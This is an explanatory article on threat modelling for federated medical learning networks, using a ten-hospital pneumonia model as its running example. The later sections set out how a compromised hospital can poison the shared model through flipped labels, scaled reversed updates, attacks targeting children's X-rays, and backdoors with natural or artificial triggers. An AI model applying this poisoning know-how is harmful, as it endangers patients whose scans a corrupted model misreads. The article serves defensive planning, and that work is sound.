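# Planning for attacks and system abuse in federated medical learning platforms

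## How hospitals train a shared model, and where it can be attacked

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model across several institutions that keep their data and send only changes to the model. In medicine the institutions are mostly hospitals, and the data are scans, test results and doctors' notes that privacy law or hospital policy keeps on site. The model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a chest X-ray into an output such as a probability of pneumonia. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs agree with doctors' labels for known cases. This requires many cases, and no single hospital has enough for rare diseases or unusual patients.

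Children make up only about 1% of public medical image collections, and models trained on adults misjudged the position of newborns' breathing tubes by 4.30 cm on average. An international team then trained a model hospital by hospital on almost 3,000 X-rays from 30 neonatal intensive care units in 20 countries, without the images leaving the hospitals. The average error fell to 0.67 cm, according to Informationsdienst Wissenschaft's *KI in der Kindermedizin* (2026).

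Keeping records at each hospital removes one large target, a central database of everybody's patients. But nobody outside a hospital can then check what it trained on, even though all the hospitals may use the resulting model to read scans. Canada's Digital Health & Discovery Platform, which builds such a network, acknowledged in October 2026 that a federated design cannot guarantee privacy by itself, since even a trained model can reveal sensitive information. The platform's *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action* describes the design.

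### One round of training

Suppose ten hospitals want a model to flag pneumonia on chest X-rays. Each hospital has 10,000 labelled X-rays, and all ten take part in each of 50 training rounds, with equal weight. Each has a node, an on-site computer that trains the model on local data and exchanges files with the coordinator. The coordinator runs the central server, combines the hospitals' contributions and sends back the shared model.

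A round starts when the coordinator sends the current shared model, along with a training program, to the ten nodes. Each node takes a small batch of its own X-rays, runs them through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, one such step is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla \ell(w; b)$$

where $w$ is the list of parameters, $b$ is the batch, $\ell(w;b)$ is the model's error on that batch, $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient (the direction in which the error grows fastest) and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With batches of 50 images, one pass through 10,000 X-rays takes 200 steps.

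The node then subtracts the model it received from the model it now has. The difference is the update, and the node sends that to the coordinator, without any X-rays. The coordinator averages the ten updates and adds the average to the old shared model, which gives the starting point for the next round. The usual rule for this is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced at Google:

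$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k^{t}, \qquad \Delta_k^{t} = w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$$

Here $w_t$ and $w_{t+1}$ are the shared model before and after round $t$. $K$ is the number of hospitals, and $k$ identifies one of them. $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is hospital $k$'s model after local training, so $\Delta_k^{t}$ is its update. $n_k$ is the number of training examples at hospital $k$, $n$ is the total across all hospitals, and $n_k/n$ is the weight given to that hospital's update. McMahan and colleagues wrote the rule as an average of whole models, which is equivalent because the weights add up to one.

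Each of the ten hospitals has a share of 10,000/100,000, or 0.1. Suppose one parameter is 0.50, training at each of nine hospitals raises it by 0.02, and training at the tenth lowers it by 0.08. The average change is (9 × 0.02 − 0.08)/10 = 0.01, so the parameter moves to 0.51. The coordinator repeats this calculation for every parameter. The arithmetic is the same whether the −0.08 comes from an unusual patient population or from poisoning, which means corrupting the shared model with falsified training data or updates.

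Platforms can choose whether to weight hospitals by data size. In *Real-World Federated Learning in Radiology*, Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues (2024) weighted six German university hospitals equally regardless of dataset size, and ran 1,000 rounds with 250 batches per hospital in each. When weights depend on data size, a hospital that overstates its number of examples gains influence unless somebody checks the figure. Equal weighting prevents this, but it gives a small hospital as much influence as a large one.

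Every hospital has to start each round from the same model, because averaging can otherwise fail badly. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images. The average of the two performed very poorly when they started from different random points, but did better on the full dataset than either model alone when they started from the same point. Every hospital, including one with an intruder in its systems, therefore receives a copy of the shared model in every round.

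*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) places two protections for this procedure at the step where the coordinator combines the updates. One is secure aggregation, cryptography that lets the coordinator learn the sum of the updates but no single hospital's update. The coordinator of the ten hospitals could still compute the average, because the formula needs only the sum.

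Differential privacy uses clipping and random noise to put a mathematical limit on what a result reveals about one person. Clipping shrinks any contribution above a set size, and the noise then obscures what remains. This usually reduces accuracy.

Many federated learning platforms have no built-in defence against poisoning. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 platforms and simulators from industry and universities. Most relied on simple averaging, and only three listed a method for resisting poisoned updates.

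### Networks in operation, and who takes part in them

Germany's RACOON network exists to make radiology images usable for research. It has nodes at all of the country's university hospitals, 38 by Bujotzek and colleagues' count, and a central environment that also monitors the nodes. According to Network University Medicine's *About the project*, the project's activities include independent security audits and penetration tests, and the system meets the requirements for routine diagnostic use. The six-hospital experiment trained a model to outline three kinds of abnormality on lung CT scans.

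The Cancer AI Alliance in the United States has fewer members, but its combined data cover more than one million patients, according to Dana-Farber Cancer Institute. Dana-Farber founded it with Fred Hutch Cancer Center, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and Johns Hopkins University to find patterns in cancer records, especially for rare cancers. In March 2026, the four centers were testing the platform with eight pilot projects (Fred Hutch, 2026). One project aims to predict which bone metastases need early radiation. For that project, each center trains on roughly 70% of its data and keeps the rest for testing.

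The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) runs a third network. In 2026 it is funding four centers, in Florida, North Carolina, South Carolina and Texas, to jointly adapt the medical language model MedGemma to better match patients to clinical trials. Each site trains a set of small add-on parameters, which the sites then combine. The members have been working on a membership agreement, and NCI's *Federated Learning* describes the bylaws as still in progress.

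In all three, the hospitals supply the data, the labels and the computers. The coordinator may be a research institute, a public agency or a company. *Navigating real-world challenges* describes a pathology network whose server was in a network belonging to the drug company Roche, on Amazon's cloud in Frankfurt. Roche was also one of the three members that trained the model. McMahan and colleagues conceded from the start that federated learning still requires some trust in the server.

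Researchers submit jobs, which are code sent through the platform to run on hospitals' data. On the Canadian platform, a researcher can see only table names, record counts and date ranges from outside, and needs each hospital's approval before running anything on the records. That approval offers little protection if nobody at the hospital can read the code. In *Implementing a Nordic-Baltic Federated Health Data Network*, Chomutare, Babic and colleagues (2024) concluded from a network of six sites in five countries that every site needs someone who thoroughly understands the code of every job, but they acknowledged that sites did not always have the right expertise. Reading the code is unlikely to get easier, because Fred Hutch is testing a tool in which one AI agent writes the analysis code and another executes it. The alliance has already used the tool on data from all four centers.

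The software supplier provides the platform that every node runs, so a flaw in that platform is present at every hospital. Chomutare and colleagues used NVIDIA FLARE, and RACOON's nodes run a platform built on Kaapana alongside annotation tools from other vendors.

Clinicians and patients use the shared model, generally without seeing how it was trained. Patients are involved both as the people whose records train the model and as the people whose scans it analyzes.

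### Hospital networks and phone networks

McMahan and colleagues designed federated averaging for phones, where it improves features such as keyboard suggestions, and much of the security research is still about phones. Researchers call training across phones "cross-device" and training across organisations "cross-silo". The figures below come from a survey by Avent and colleagues, who also assume phones unless they say otherwise.

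| | Hospital network | Phone network |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 2 to 100 | 1 million to 10 billion |
| Participants in one round | Possibly all | 50 to 5,000, by sampling |
| Appearances of one member | Possibly every round | Probably one in the whole training |
| Identity | The coordinator can address each member by name | The coordinator cannot address individual phones |
| Availability | Almost always | A fraction at any time; at least 5% drop out during a round |

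*A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) points out that hospitals can all take part in training together because their nodes usually sit in data centres. Phones are available less consistently because they depend on battery charge and wi-fi.

This difference affects how published attacks should be interpreted. Many assume that the attacker takes part in every round or controls 20% to 50% of the participants. Chen and colleagues argue that both assumptions are unrealistic for phones. If the server picks 10% of the phones at random each round, a given phone has a 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, chance of taking part in five particular rounds. If the server picks 10 phones out of 100, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a given round.

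The objection is reasonable, but it does not hold for the ten hospitals, because an attacker inside one of them takes part in all 50 rounds and has a tenth of the influence on each. A single phone in a round of 50 to 5,000 phones has between 2% and 0.02%. Two compromised hospitals have 20% of the influence, and four put four attackers in every round. Chen and colleagues found that several attacks weaken under realistic conditions, but this gives planners little reassurance to the extent that the weakening comes from random selection. Some of it comes from differences between members' data, which hospitals have too.

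Hospitals have an advantage over phone networks because they know one another through contracts. An attacker cannot register a thousand invented hospitals, and when an update looks wrong, there is an institution to call, audit or suspend.

### From the hospital database to the released model

Suppose hospital 7 contributes an update in round 20. Someone could interfere at each of these places along its way:

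1. In the image archive, where the X-rays and their reports are stored, anyone with write access could alter the pictures or the text that the labels come from.
2. During selection and labelling, a person or a faulty tool could attach wrong labels. Outsiders would have trouble noticing. In RACOON the researchers could not inspect the data directly, and Bujotzek and colleagues discovered certain inconsistencies in annotation only because the model did notably worse at particular sites. Those were honest inconsistencies.
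3. On the node, an attacker has no need of false X-rays, since whoever controls the machine can send any list of numbers as an update. A harmful job could also read records there that it has no business reading.
4. On the connection to the coordinator, an intruder could copy or change the update in transit, or log in with stolen credentials. The pathology network's server accepted connections only from listed addresses. That keeps strangers out, but it does not stop an attacker who is already working from inside a listed hospital.
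5. At the coordinator's server, an insider or intruder could read individual updates where the network does not use secure aggregation, and could replace the average with something else.
6. On the way back, the next shared model and its training program go to all ten nodes. A tampered program would run inside ten hospitals, next to their patient records.
7. At release, the coordinator chooses a checkpoint, a saved copy of the shared model from a known round. Someone could swap the file after testing, or tamper with the test data so that a bad model passes.
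8. In the clinic, a person who can query the model could attempt membership inference, which means working out whether a given patient's record was used to train it. A person who knows of a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs with a certain feature, could supply that feature.

Hospital 7 controls its archive, labelling and node, and the coordinator cannot see any of them. The hospitals see only the model that the coordinator sends back, because the coordinator controls the server and the checkpoints. A false label entered at hospital 7 can therefore lead to a misread scan at hospital 2, whose staff cannot access the records that would explain the error.

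## Writing the threat model for a hospital network

A threat model states what a system must protect, which attackers it must withstand and whose honesty it relies on. Without one, two hospitals can agree that their network is "secure" and mean different things. Some federated designs assume an "honest but curious" attacker, who eavesdrops but never interferes. Others assume an active attacker, who may change or break the system's operation, according to the UK Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Implementation challenges in privacy preserving federated learning* (2024). A plan written only for eavesdroppers doesn't protect against poisoning, even if its encryption is strong.

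The planners first list what the network must protect, draw its data flows and write down whom they trust for what. Then they list the attackers and each one's access and motive, score the threats, and choose controls. They must also make someone responsible for any remaining risk. *Threat Modelling for AI/ML-Based Healthcare Systems* (Jaal, 2024) describes a similar procedure from Microsoft, which ends with a check that the mitigations work.

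### What must be protected

The ten hospitals with the pneumonia model have four things to protect, and it helps to write each as a statement that somebody could find to be false:

- Patient data: nobody outside a hospital can read its X-rays, or work out from the model whether a given patient's record helped to train it.
- Correctness: the released model finds pneumonia at each of the ten hospitals at least as well as the version before it, and contains no backdoor.
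- Availability: training can lose a hospital for a week without starting over, and radiologists can work without the model.
- The consortium's trust: after an incident, the members can establish from records who sent what, and when. A hospital that cannot get an answer may leave and take its 10,000 X-rays with it.

These aims conflict because secure aggregation, which protects patients by hiding each hospital's update, also hides falsified updates. The planners therefore need to rank the aims before they choose controls. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a US industry body that advises the government, has published a ranking for committees that approve AI tools. Its *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) puts patient safety first. An unmitigated security risk that could endanger patients disqualifies a tool regardless of its clinical benefit. A committee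 may accept other risks if it documents the decision, adds compensating controls and sets a repair deadline.

### Drawing the data flows

A data flow diagram has four kinds of elements: outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them. In the diagram for the ten hospitals, the outside parties are researchers and clinicians. The processes are training on a node and averaging at the coordinator, and the data stores are the image archives and saved checkpoints. The flows are updates, shared models and jobs.

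The choice of element determines which threats the planners consider. Jaal and Bahsi, in *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, found earlier studies that drew the trained model as an outside party. The method considers only two threats to outside parties, impersonation and denial of responsibility, so those studies left out tampering with the model and theft of what it contains. Jaal and Bahsi instead drew the registry of saved models as a data store. The coordinator's checkpoints also belong in that category.

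The method is STRIDE, which two Microsoft engineers devised in 1999. Its name comes from the initials of six threats, and planners check which of them apply to each element of the diagram.

| Threat | Meaning | In the ten-hospital network |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | An outsider logs in as hospital 7 |
| Tampering | Changing data or code | Someone swaps a checkpoint after testing |
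| Repudiation | Denying an action | Hospital 7 denies sending an update, and no log settles it |
| Information disclosure | Showing data to someone without permission | Coordinator staff infer patient details from an update |
| Denial of service | Using up or blocking what the service needs | Ransomware stops three nodes in round 20 |
| Elevation of privilege | Doing more than one's role allows | A researcher with permission to count records copies them |

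Planners then draw trust boundaries, lines that separate parts of the system with different levels of access. They usually examine only the data flows that cross a boundary. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare case study, has eight such zones and treats traffic within each as secure because of mutual trust. If planners for a hospital network draw one boundary around the whole consortium, all updates become internal traffic and the analysis misses poisoning. The coordinator and each hospital therefore need their own boundaries. For the ten hospitals, planners then have 20 crossings to examine in every round, as ten models go out and ten updates come back.

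Jaal concluded that attacks on a machine-learning model first need a conventional attack, such as a break-in, and that planners should therefore analyse both together. This is true for an outsider, but a dishonest member of a federated network needs no break-in because it already has a node and an account and takes part in every training round.

### Whom the network trusts, and for what

Two European projects, TRUMPET and FLUTE, have documented their trust assumptions in unusual detail. TRUMPET developed a federated platform for cancer hospitals. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, its initial list of threats included a curious coordinator, interception of traffic, insiders who disrupt training, and inference of patients' identities from model updates. FLUTE, a prostate cancer project, builds on TRUMPET and defined its threat model first. HL7 Europe's *Requirements Federated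 Learning and mUlti-party computation Techniques for prostatE cancer* sets out the assumptions of both projects.

The mildest assumption is that all parties are honest but curious, which here means that they follow the protocol and do not collude. It fails if even one hospital is compromised. Under this assumption, the coordinator's staff in the ten-hospital network could still study hospital 3's updates for hints about its patients, so the plan needs protection against that but not against false labels.

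TRUMPET's stronger option assumes that at least 80% of parties are honest, and FLUTE generalises this to any fraction. Whether a network meets the threshold can depend on whether planners count hospitals or X-rays. Suppose we change the example so that one hospital has 60,000 X-rays and the other nine have 10,000 each. If only the largest hospital is dishonest, 90% of the hospitals are honest, but they hold only 60% of the X-rays.

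| What must be 80% honest | Ten equal hospitals | One hospital with 60,000 X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Any two may be bad | Any two may be bad, including the large one |
| Hospitals and the coordinator | Any two of 11 may be bad | Any two of 11 may be bad |
| X-rays | Any two hospitals may be bad | Any three small hospitals may be bad, but not the large one |

If the large hospital and one small hospital are dishonest, 80% of the hospitals are still honest, but the dishonest ones hold 70,000 of the 150,000 X-rays, or 47%. If the threat model instead assumes that honest hospitals hold at least 80% of the X-rays, dishonest hospitals can hold at most 30,000. Under that assumption, up to three small hospitals can be dishonest, but the large one cannot.

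For poisoning, the planners should count X-rays if the coordinator weights updates by data size, because a hospital's share of the X-rays is then also its share of the influence. They should count hospitals if all hospitals have equal weight, as in the running example, where three small hospitals have 30% of the influence even if they hold only 20% of the images.

TRUMPET's requirement that 80% of parties be honest counts the coordinator as a party. With 11 parties, at least nine must be honest, and the other two could be two hospitals or one hospital and the coordinator. These cases are very different because the coordinator handles everyone's updates. The second combination is plausible, as Roche's double role in the pathology network shows.

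FLUTE's count also includes "innovators", presumably the researchers and companies that want a model trained. Four innovators would bring the total to 15 parties. Three of the 15 may be bad, and all three could be hospitals. Adding four trustworthy companies would therefore loosen the requirement on the hospitals without making any hospital safer.

FLUTE also considers data hubs, which pool several institutions' records in one large database. If hospitals 8, 9 and 10 join through a hub, the network has eight data owners and a coordinator. If at least 80% of these nine parties must be honest, one may be bad. If that one is the hub, 30% of the X-rays are bad. A plan that counts the hub as one party leaves out the possibility that the hub is honest but hospital 9 supplies false records or colludes with somebody else.

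FLUTE also adds the chip maker to the threat model. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a processor that is meant to keep code and data hidden even from whoever runs the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, presents enclaves as a simpler alternative to federated learning, which does not ensure that members contribute honest data or compute honestly. Hospitals would send encrypted records to an enclave, and only the trained model would come out. The hospitals would then depend on the processor's manufacturer, and FLUTE's planners point out that most chip makers are outside Europe. They therefore consider three cases, in which all enclaves are honest, a certain fraction are, or none can be trusted. Each case can be combined with any of the three assumptions about the parties, which gives nine combinations.

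The middle case adds little if all ten nodes have chips from one maker, because a malicious maker would compromise all ten enclaves at once. FLUTE's planners suggest combining processors from several makers in a design that fails only if every maker is malicious.

### Attackers, their access and their motives

What an outsider can do with hospital 7's credentials depends on the stolen account. A password for the connection to the coordinator lets the outsider download the shared model and send false updates, but not read X-rays. Control of the node lets the outsider do all three. The most likely motive is money. According to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026), foreign ransomware gangs carry out the vast majority of ransomware attacks on US health care, hoping for a large payout. Such a gang is more likely to encrypt the node or steal records than to teach the model to miss pneumonia,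 though it could threaten to do that too.

Contracts do little against an intruder who is using a hospital's account. *FuSeFL* (2025), a design for hospitals and other institutions, assumes that members follow the protocol, partly because regulations and formal agreements limit the risk that they deviate from it. That is a fair assumption about a hospital's management, but it does not cover the intruder.

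An insider at a hospital has legitimate access to records, labels or the node. The motive may be curiosity, a grudge or money. Curiosity is well documented. Many of the small privacy breaches that US providers reported for 2024 involved employees who looked up co-workers, relatives or friends, according to the US health department's *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information*. An insider who can open a record can sometimes also edit the report that the training label comes from.

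A dishonest researcher with an account on the platform and permission to submit jobs may seek data for a second study that no ethics committee approved, or may continue working after an approval has expired. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) treats such people as its main adversaries. They have valid credentials but lack valid approval for a particular request, or they try something outside their role. The paper proposes checking approval at every action as well as at entry, and refusing the request when a check fails.

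Someone who controls the coordinator can read unprotected updates, alter the average and overwrite checkpoints. This could be an intruder, an employee or the organisation running it, such as a company with a commercial interest in the hospitals' data.

An intruder in a software supplier's systems could send a tampered release to all ten hospitals, so even a well-meaning supplier can be dangerous.

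Several hospitals could collude, for example to learn about a competitor's patients. If nine of the ten pooled their updates, they could subtract these from the total to get the tenth hospital's update, even with secure aggregation. Two colluding hospitals would learn only the sum of the other eight updates. Deliberate collusion seems unlikely, but one intruder inside two hospitals that share a login system has the same powers as two colluding hospitals. The planners should therefore treat hospitals that one person or group could control, such as two with a common administrator, as a single party.

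### How often intruders get into hospitals

Attacks on US health care are common enough that a hospital network should plan for a compromised member as an ordinary event. Health care had the most incidents of any critical sector in the FBI's count for 2025, with 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches, or 642 in total, according to the AHA. Financial services came second with 447. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 3,611 ransomware complaints overall, so about one in eight came from health care. These counts include only cases that victims reported to the FBI's online complaint centre.

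Breached organisations must notify the health department, which keeps a separate count. By 3 October 2025 it had received reports of 364 hacking incidents that year, affecting more than 33 million people, according to AHA (2025). The department's latest full analysis, for 2024, lists 663 breaches that each affected at least 500 people, and hacking caused 534 of them. Health care providers, including clinics and doctors' practices as well as hospitals, reported 505. Investigators often found that an organisation had introduced multi-factor login, which asks for more than a password, only after a breach.

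Suppliers are a growing concern for planners because hospitals share them. Outside companies that handle patient data were involved in 43% of US healthcare breaches in the first half of 2026 (Rosanes, 2026, *Vendors caused most of June's biggest health data breaches*). One attack on Oracle Health, which supplies hospitals with record software, exposed the data of nearly 20 million people. That total emerged only in October 2026 and was far higher than earlier filings and patient notices had indicated (Kovacs, 2026, *Oracle Health Data Breach Tally Climbs to Nearly 20 Million*). A hospital may therefore take part in many rounds of training before it learns how far an intruder got.

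Shared suppliers also undermine the 80% assumption, because one breach can compromise several hospitals at once. Suppose each of the ten hospitals has a 5% chance of compromise during the 50 rounds, independently of the others. The 5% is an invented figure, since the official reports give counts but no rate per hospital. The chance of at least one compromised hospital is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The chance of three or more, which would break the assumption, is only about 1.2%. If there is also a 2% chance that an attacker gets into all ten nodes through the common platform, the chance of three or more rises to about 3.1%, and most of that comes from the platform.

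Neither the health department's count nor the FBI's measures how often medical models are poisoned. The health department sorts breaches into hacking, unauthorised access, theft, loss and improper disposal, and the FBI's crime types have no entry for falsified training data. An intruder who changed labels at hospital 7 and stole nothing might not appear in either count. Planners therefore have to judge how likely poisoning is. Break-ins are common, but intruders with a reason to corrupt a diagnosis are probably much rarer.

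### Scoring the threats

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide includes a threat model template with eight threats. Five have a reference number from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Each row has space for a scenario, likelihood, impact, risk score, controls and residual risk, the risk that remains with the controls in place.

The table below fills in four rows of the template for the pneumonia model. The template rates likelihood and impact as low, medium or high but has no formula for the score. In this example, low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, and the score is likelihood times impact. The ratings are illustrative judgements. The template has a line for approval but no column for an owner, so the last column here is added for that.

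| Threat | Scenario | Risk | Controls | Residual risk | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data poisoning (AML.T0020) | An intruder at hospital 7 relabels pneumonia X-rays as healthy | 2 × 3 = 6 | A second person approves bulk label changes; robust aggregation; tests at every hospital before release | 1 × 3 = 3 | The consortium's clinical safety lead |
| Adversarial input (AML.T0015) | Someone alters a patient's X-ray so that the released model misses pneumonia | 1 × 3 = 3 | Few people can write to the archive; a radiologist reads every X-ray | 1 × 2 = 2 | Head of radiology at each hospital |
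| Model inversion (AML.T0024) | A user queries the released model to reconstruct features of a training X-ray | 1 × 2 = 2 | Limits on queries; differential privacy | 1 × 1 = 1 | The consortium's privacy officer |
| Supply chain compromise (AML.T0010) | A tampered platform release gives an attacker control of all ten nodes | 2 × 3 = 6 | Signed releases; a trial on a node without patient data; each hospital can disconnect | 2 × 2 = 4 | The consortium's security lead |

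Poisoning and supply chain compromise have the same score before controls are applied, but the supply chain risk is higher afterward. A digital signature proves that a release came from the supplier, but it offers no protection if an intruder is inside the supplier's systems. The ability to disconnect limits the damage without making the attack less likely.

A known weakness of multiplying likelihood by impact is that a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can both score 3. For poisoning, the residual score of 3 means a model could still miss pneumonia at ten hospitals. The planners should review every threat with an impact of 3 individually, whatever its total. Under the council's patient safety rule, the committee could not accept the poisoning risk without the controls in its row.

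The template's other four rows have little relevance to the pneumonia model. Two cover prompt injection, in which hidden or crafted text manipulates a language model, and one covers AI agents that act without authorisation. These three would matter to the Cancer AI Alliance, whose agents write and run analysis code. The fourth covers cloning a model through repeated queries, which an intruder at hospital 7 does not need to do because the node already holds a copy.

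More important for a hospital network are the threats that have no row:

- A falsified update. The template's poisoning scenario is a corrupted data feed, and no check on labels would catch invented numbers sent from the node.
- Patient information in an individual update. The template's inversion scenario concerns the model's outputs. Elsewhere in the guide, the council does acknowledge that updates can leak training data, and asks for differential privacy or secure aggregation where they involve patient information.
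- A coordinator that replaces the average, or sends one hospital a different model from the rest.
- Collusion between hospitals, or between a hospital and the coordinator.
- A job that runs outside its approval.
- Loss of availability, such as ransomware that removes three hospitals in the middle of training.

### When the plan trusts the coordinator without saying so

Suppose the ten hospitals' plan includes encrypted connections, robust aggregation, a test on 2,000 reserved X-rays before release and a checkpoint saved after every round. It covers compromised hospitals at length but omits the possibility of a compromised coordinator.

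In round 30, an intruder with a stolen administrator password replaces the new shared model on the coordinator's server with one that contains a backdoor. The encrypted connections deliver it intact to all ten hospitals. Robust aggregation doesn't stop it, because that step has already finished combining ten honest updates. The model passes its test because none of the 2,000 test images contains the trigger, and the intruder could have edited the result anyway. When a radiologist at hospital 2 reports an unusual pattern of missed pneumonia, the checkpoints the network would use to restore an earlier model are on the same server. The four controls work as designed, but they all depend on the coordinator.

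A rule requiring 80% of parties to be honest would not have exposed the gap, because a network of ten honest hospitals and one dishonest coordinator has 11 parties and is 91% honest. That percentage weights all parties equally, but with ordinary averaging the coordinator determines the entire model.

*FuSeFL* states that its design requires one trusted server, a second server that may be curious but follows the protocol, no collusion between them, and a trusted party that routes messages so that hospitals do not know their partners. Writing these assumptions down is useful because even a hospital that doubts its consortium could meet them all knows what to ask about.

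For the ten hospitals, the missing sentence would be "The coordinator averages the updates correctly, sends every hospital the same model and never alters a checkpoint." Once this is written down, the members can look for a control for each part. In each round, they can compare digital fingerprints of the models they receive to check that every hospital got the same one. Two hospitals can keep their own checkpoints. Each hospital can test the final model on X-rays that the coordinator has never held.

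The averaging is harder to check. A second institution could recompute the average from logged updates, but it would then see every hospital's individual update, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. If the members decide against recomputing the average, they accept the risk that the coordinator could falsify it, and the person responsible for that risk should not work for the coordinator.

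## What a compromised hospital can do to the shared model

An intruder at hospital 7 can poison the pneumonia model in two ways. In data poisoning, an intruder with access to the image archive or the labels can falsify the training data, and the node trains on it as usual. In model poisoning, an intruder who controls the node can skip the training and send made-up numbers as the update.

Data poisoning needs less access than writing the update directly, but it gives the attacker less control because the node still calculates its update from images. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a function that returns the larger of two numbers. If one input rises slightly, the output either rises by the same amount or doesn't change. The gradient is therefore always 1 or 0, and no false X-ray can turn it into 500, whereas an attacker who writes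 the update directly can enter any number.

Both methods can serve different aims, which differ in whom they harm and in whether anyone would notice from the model's overall accuracy.

| Aim | Example | Overall accuracy | What the attacker needs after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy everywhere | The model misses more pneumonia at all ten hospitals | Falls | Nothing |
| Errors in one patient group | The model misses pneumonia in children | Hardly changes if the group is small | Nothing |
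| Backdoor with a natural trigger | The model misses pneumonia in patients with a pacemaker | Hardly changes if the feature is rare | Nothing |
| Backdoor with an artificial trigger | The model misses pneumonia when a small mark is in the corner of the X-ray | Stays the same | A way to put the mark on a patient's X-ray |

### Wrong labels and altered images

An attacker can change labels without knowing anything about machine learning. Alruwaili and Moulahi (2026), in *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats*, simulated this attack on a small public breast cancer dataset, where malicious members relabelled benign tumours as malignant with a probability of 30%. A model trained on these labels would lead to healthy women having unnecessary biopsies. Relabelling malignant tumours as benign would make the model miss cancers.

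If hospital 7 flipped 30% of its labels, 3,000 of the network's 100,000 labels would be false. The other 97,000 would still pull the model towards the right answers, so the damage to overall accuracy would probably be small. An attacker can do more damage by inventing data. Shejwalkar and colleagues did this in their phone experiments by adding noise to copies of existing examples and giving the copies wrong labels. They consider 100 times the average member's data a practical limit for an attacker, but tested up to 10,000 times. If the ten hospitals weighted updates by data size, hospital 7 could raise its share of the influence from 10% to 53% by duplicating its 10,000 X-rays until it had 100,000.

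Spreading the attack over more members can also help the attacker. Alruwaili and Moulahi cite research in which the number of malicious members mattered more than how heavily each one poisoned its data. An intruder inside two hospitals that share a login system may therefore be more dangerous than one who falsifies twice as many labels at a single hospital.

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker leaves the labels correct and changes the images by amounts too small to see. A radiologist who reviewed hospital 7's labels would find nothing wrong, because an X-ray labeled "pneumonia" would show pneumonia. Reviewing labels is still worthwhile, but it protects only against false labels.

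### Falsified updates that lower accuracy everywhere

An attacker who controls the node can train honestly, reverse the sign of the result and multiply it. Suppose honest training at each of the ten hospitals would raise a parameter by 0.02. If hospital 7 reverses its update and multiplies it by $\lambda$, the shared parameter changes by

$$\frac{9 \times 0.02 - \lambda \times 0.02}{10}$$

Alruwaili and Moulahi used a factor of five. Here that gives a change of 0.008, so the model learns at 40% of its normal speed. At a factor of nine the change is zero, and above nine the model gets worse with every round. Two compromised hospitals would need a factor of only four to stop learning. In general, $m$ compromised hospitals among $K$ equal ones need a factor of $(K-m)/m$ to stop it.

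Plain averaging doesn't limit how much a hospital can scale up its update. Shejwalkar and colleagues multiplied their poisoned update by constants as large as 10²⁰, and one such update ruined the model. The next test would show that the model was useless, and the coordinator could return to the last good checkpoint. The hospitals would lose time, but no patient would get a wrong result.

A small drop in accuracy is harder to notice. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a handwriting model that could reach 85% accuracy but reaches only 78% to 82% under attack. Its operator has no reliable benchmark and may believe the model can do no better. The ten hospitals would have the same difficulty with their first pneumonia model because they would have no earlier version to compare it with.

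### Errors in one group of patients

Suppose 1,000 of the network's 100,000 X-rays show children, and half of those show pneumonia. Hospital 7 has a large children's ward and holds 800 of the children's X-rays, including 400 of the 500 that show pneumonia. An intruder relabels those 400 as healthy. This makes only 0.4% of the network's labels false, but it falsifies 80% of the labels for children with pneumonia.

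The model might still recognise pneumonia in children from what it has learned on adults. If it does not, the failure will barely affect the usual test result. Among 2,000 X-rays set aside for testing, with the same mix of patients, 20 are of children, ten of them with pneumonia. Missing all ten lowers overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Reporting results for children separately would reveal this failure, but ten cases are too few to measure a smaller decline.

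Averaging offers little protection here, because the other nine hospitals have only 200 X-rays of children between them. Hospitals train together because some have patients whom the others rarely see, but this also gives the hospitals that treat these patients unusual power over the model's results for them.

An attacker can choose an even narrower target. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe earlier work in which a single attacker made a model misclassify one chosen example with 100% success under plain averaging. Another group of researchers targeted every example belonging to a few chosen members. In a hospital network, that would mean hospital 7 trying to make the model misclassify hospital 2's patients.

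### Backdoors

To plant a backdoor, an attacker trains the model on two tasks at once. One is the ordinary task, with correct labels. The other uses images that contain the trigger and carry the label the attacker wants. Alruwaili and Moulahi write the error that the attacker minimises as

$$L = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,L_{\text{backdoor}}$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the error on ordinary images, $L_{\text{backdoor}}$ is the error on images with the trigger, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the backdoor counts. The first term is what hides the attack. As long as it carries enough weight, the model goes on reading ordinary X-rays correctly.

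Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish between natural triggers, which already occur in some images, such as a striped background behind a car, and artificial ones that the attacker adds, such as the shape of a letter F. For a hospital, a natural trigger is worse. If the trigger is a pacemaker, the model fails for everyone with a pacemaker, even after the attacker has left. Someone has to add an artificial trigger to a particular patient's X-ray, which in practice requires access to the treating hospital's archive.

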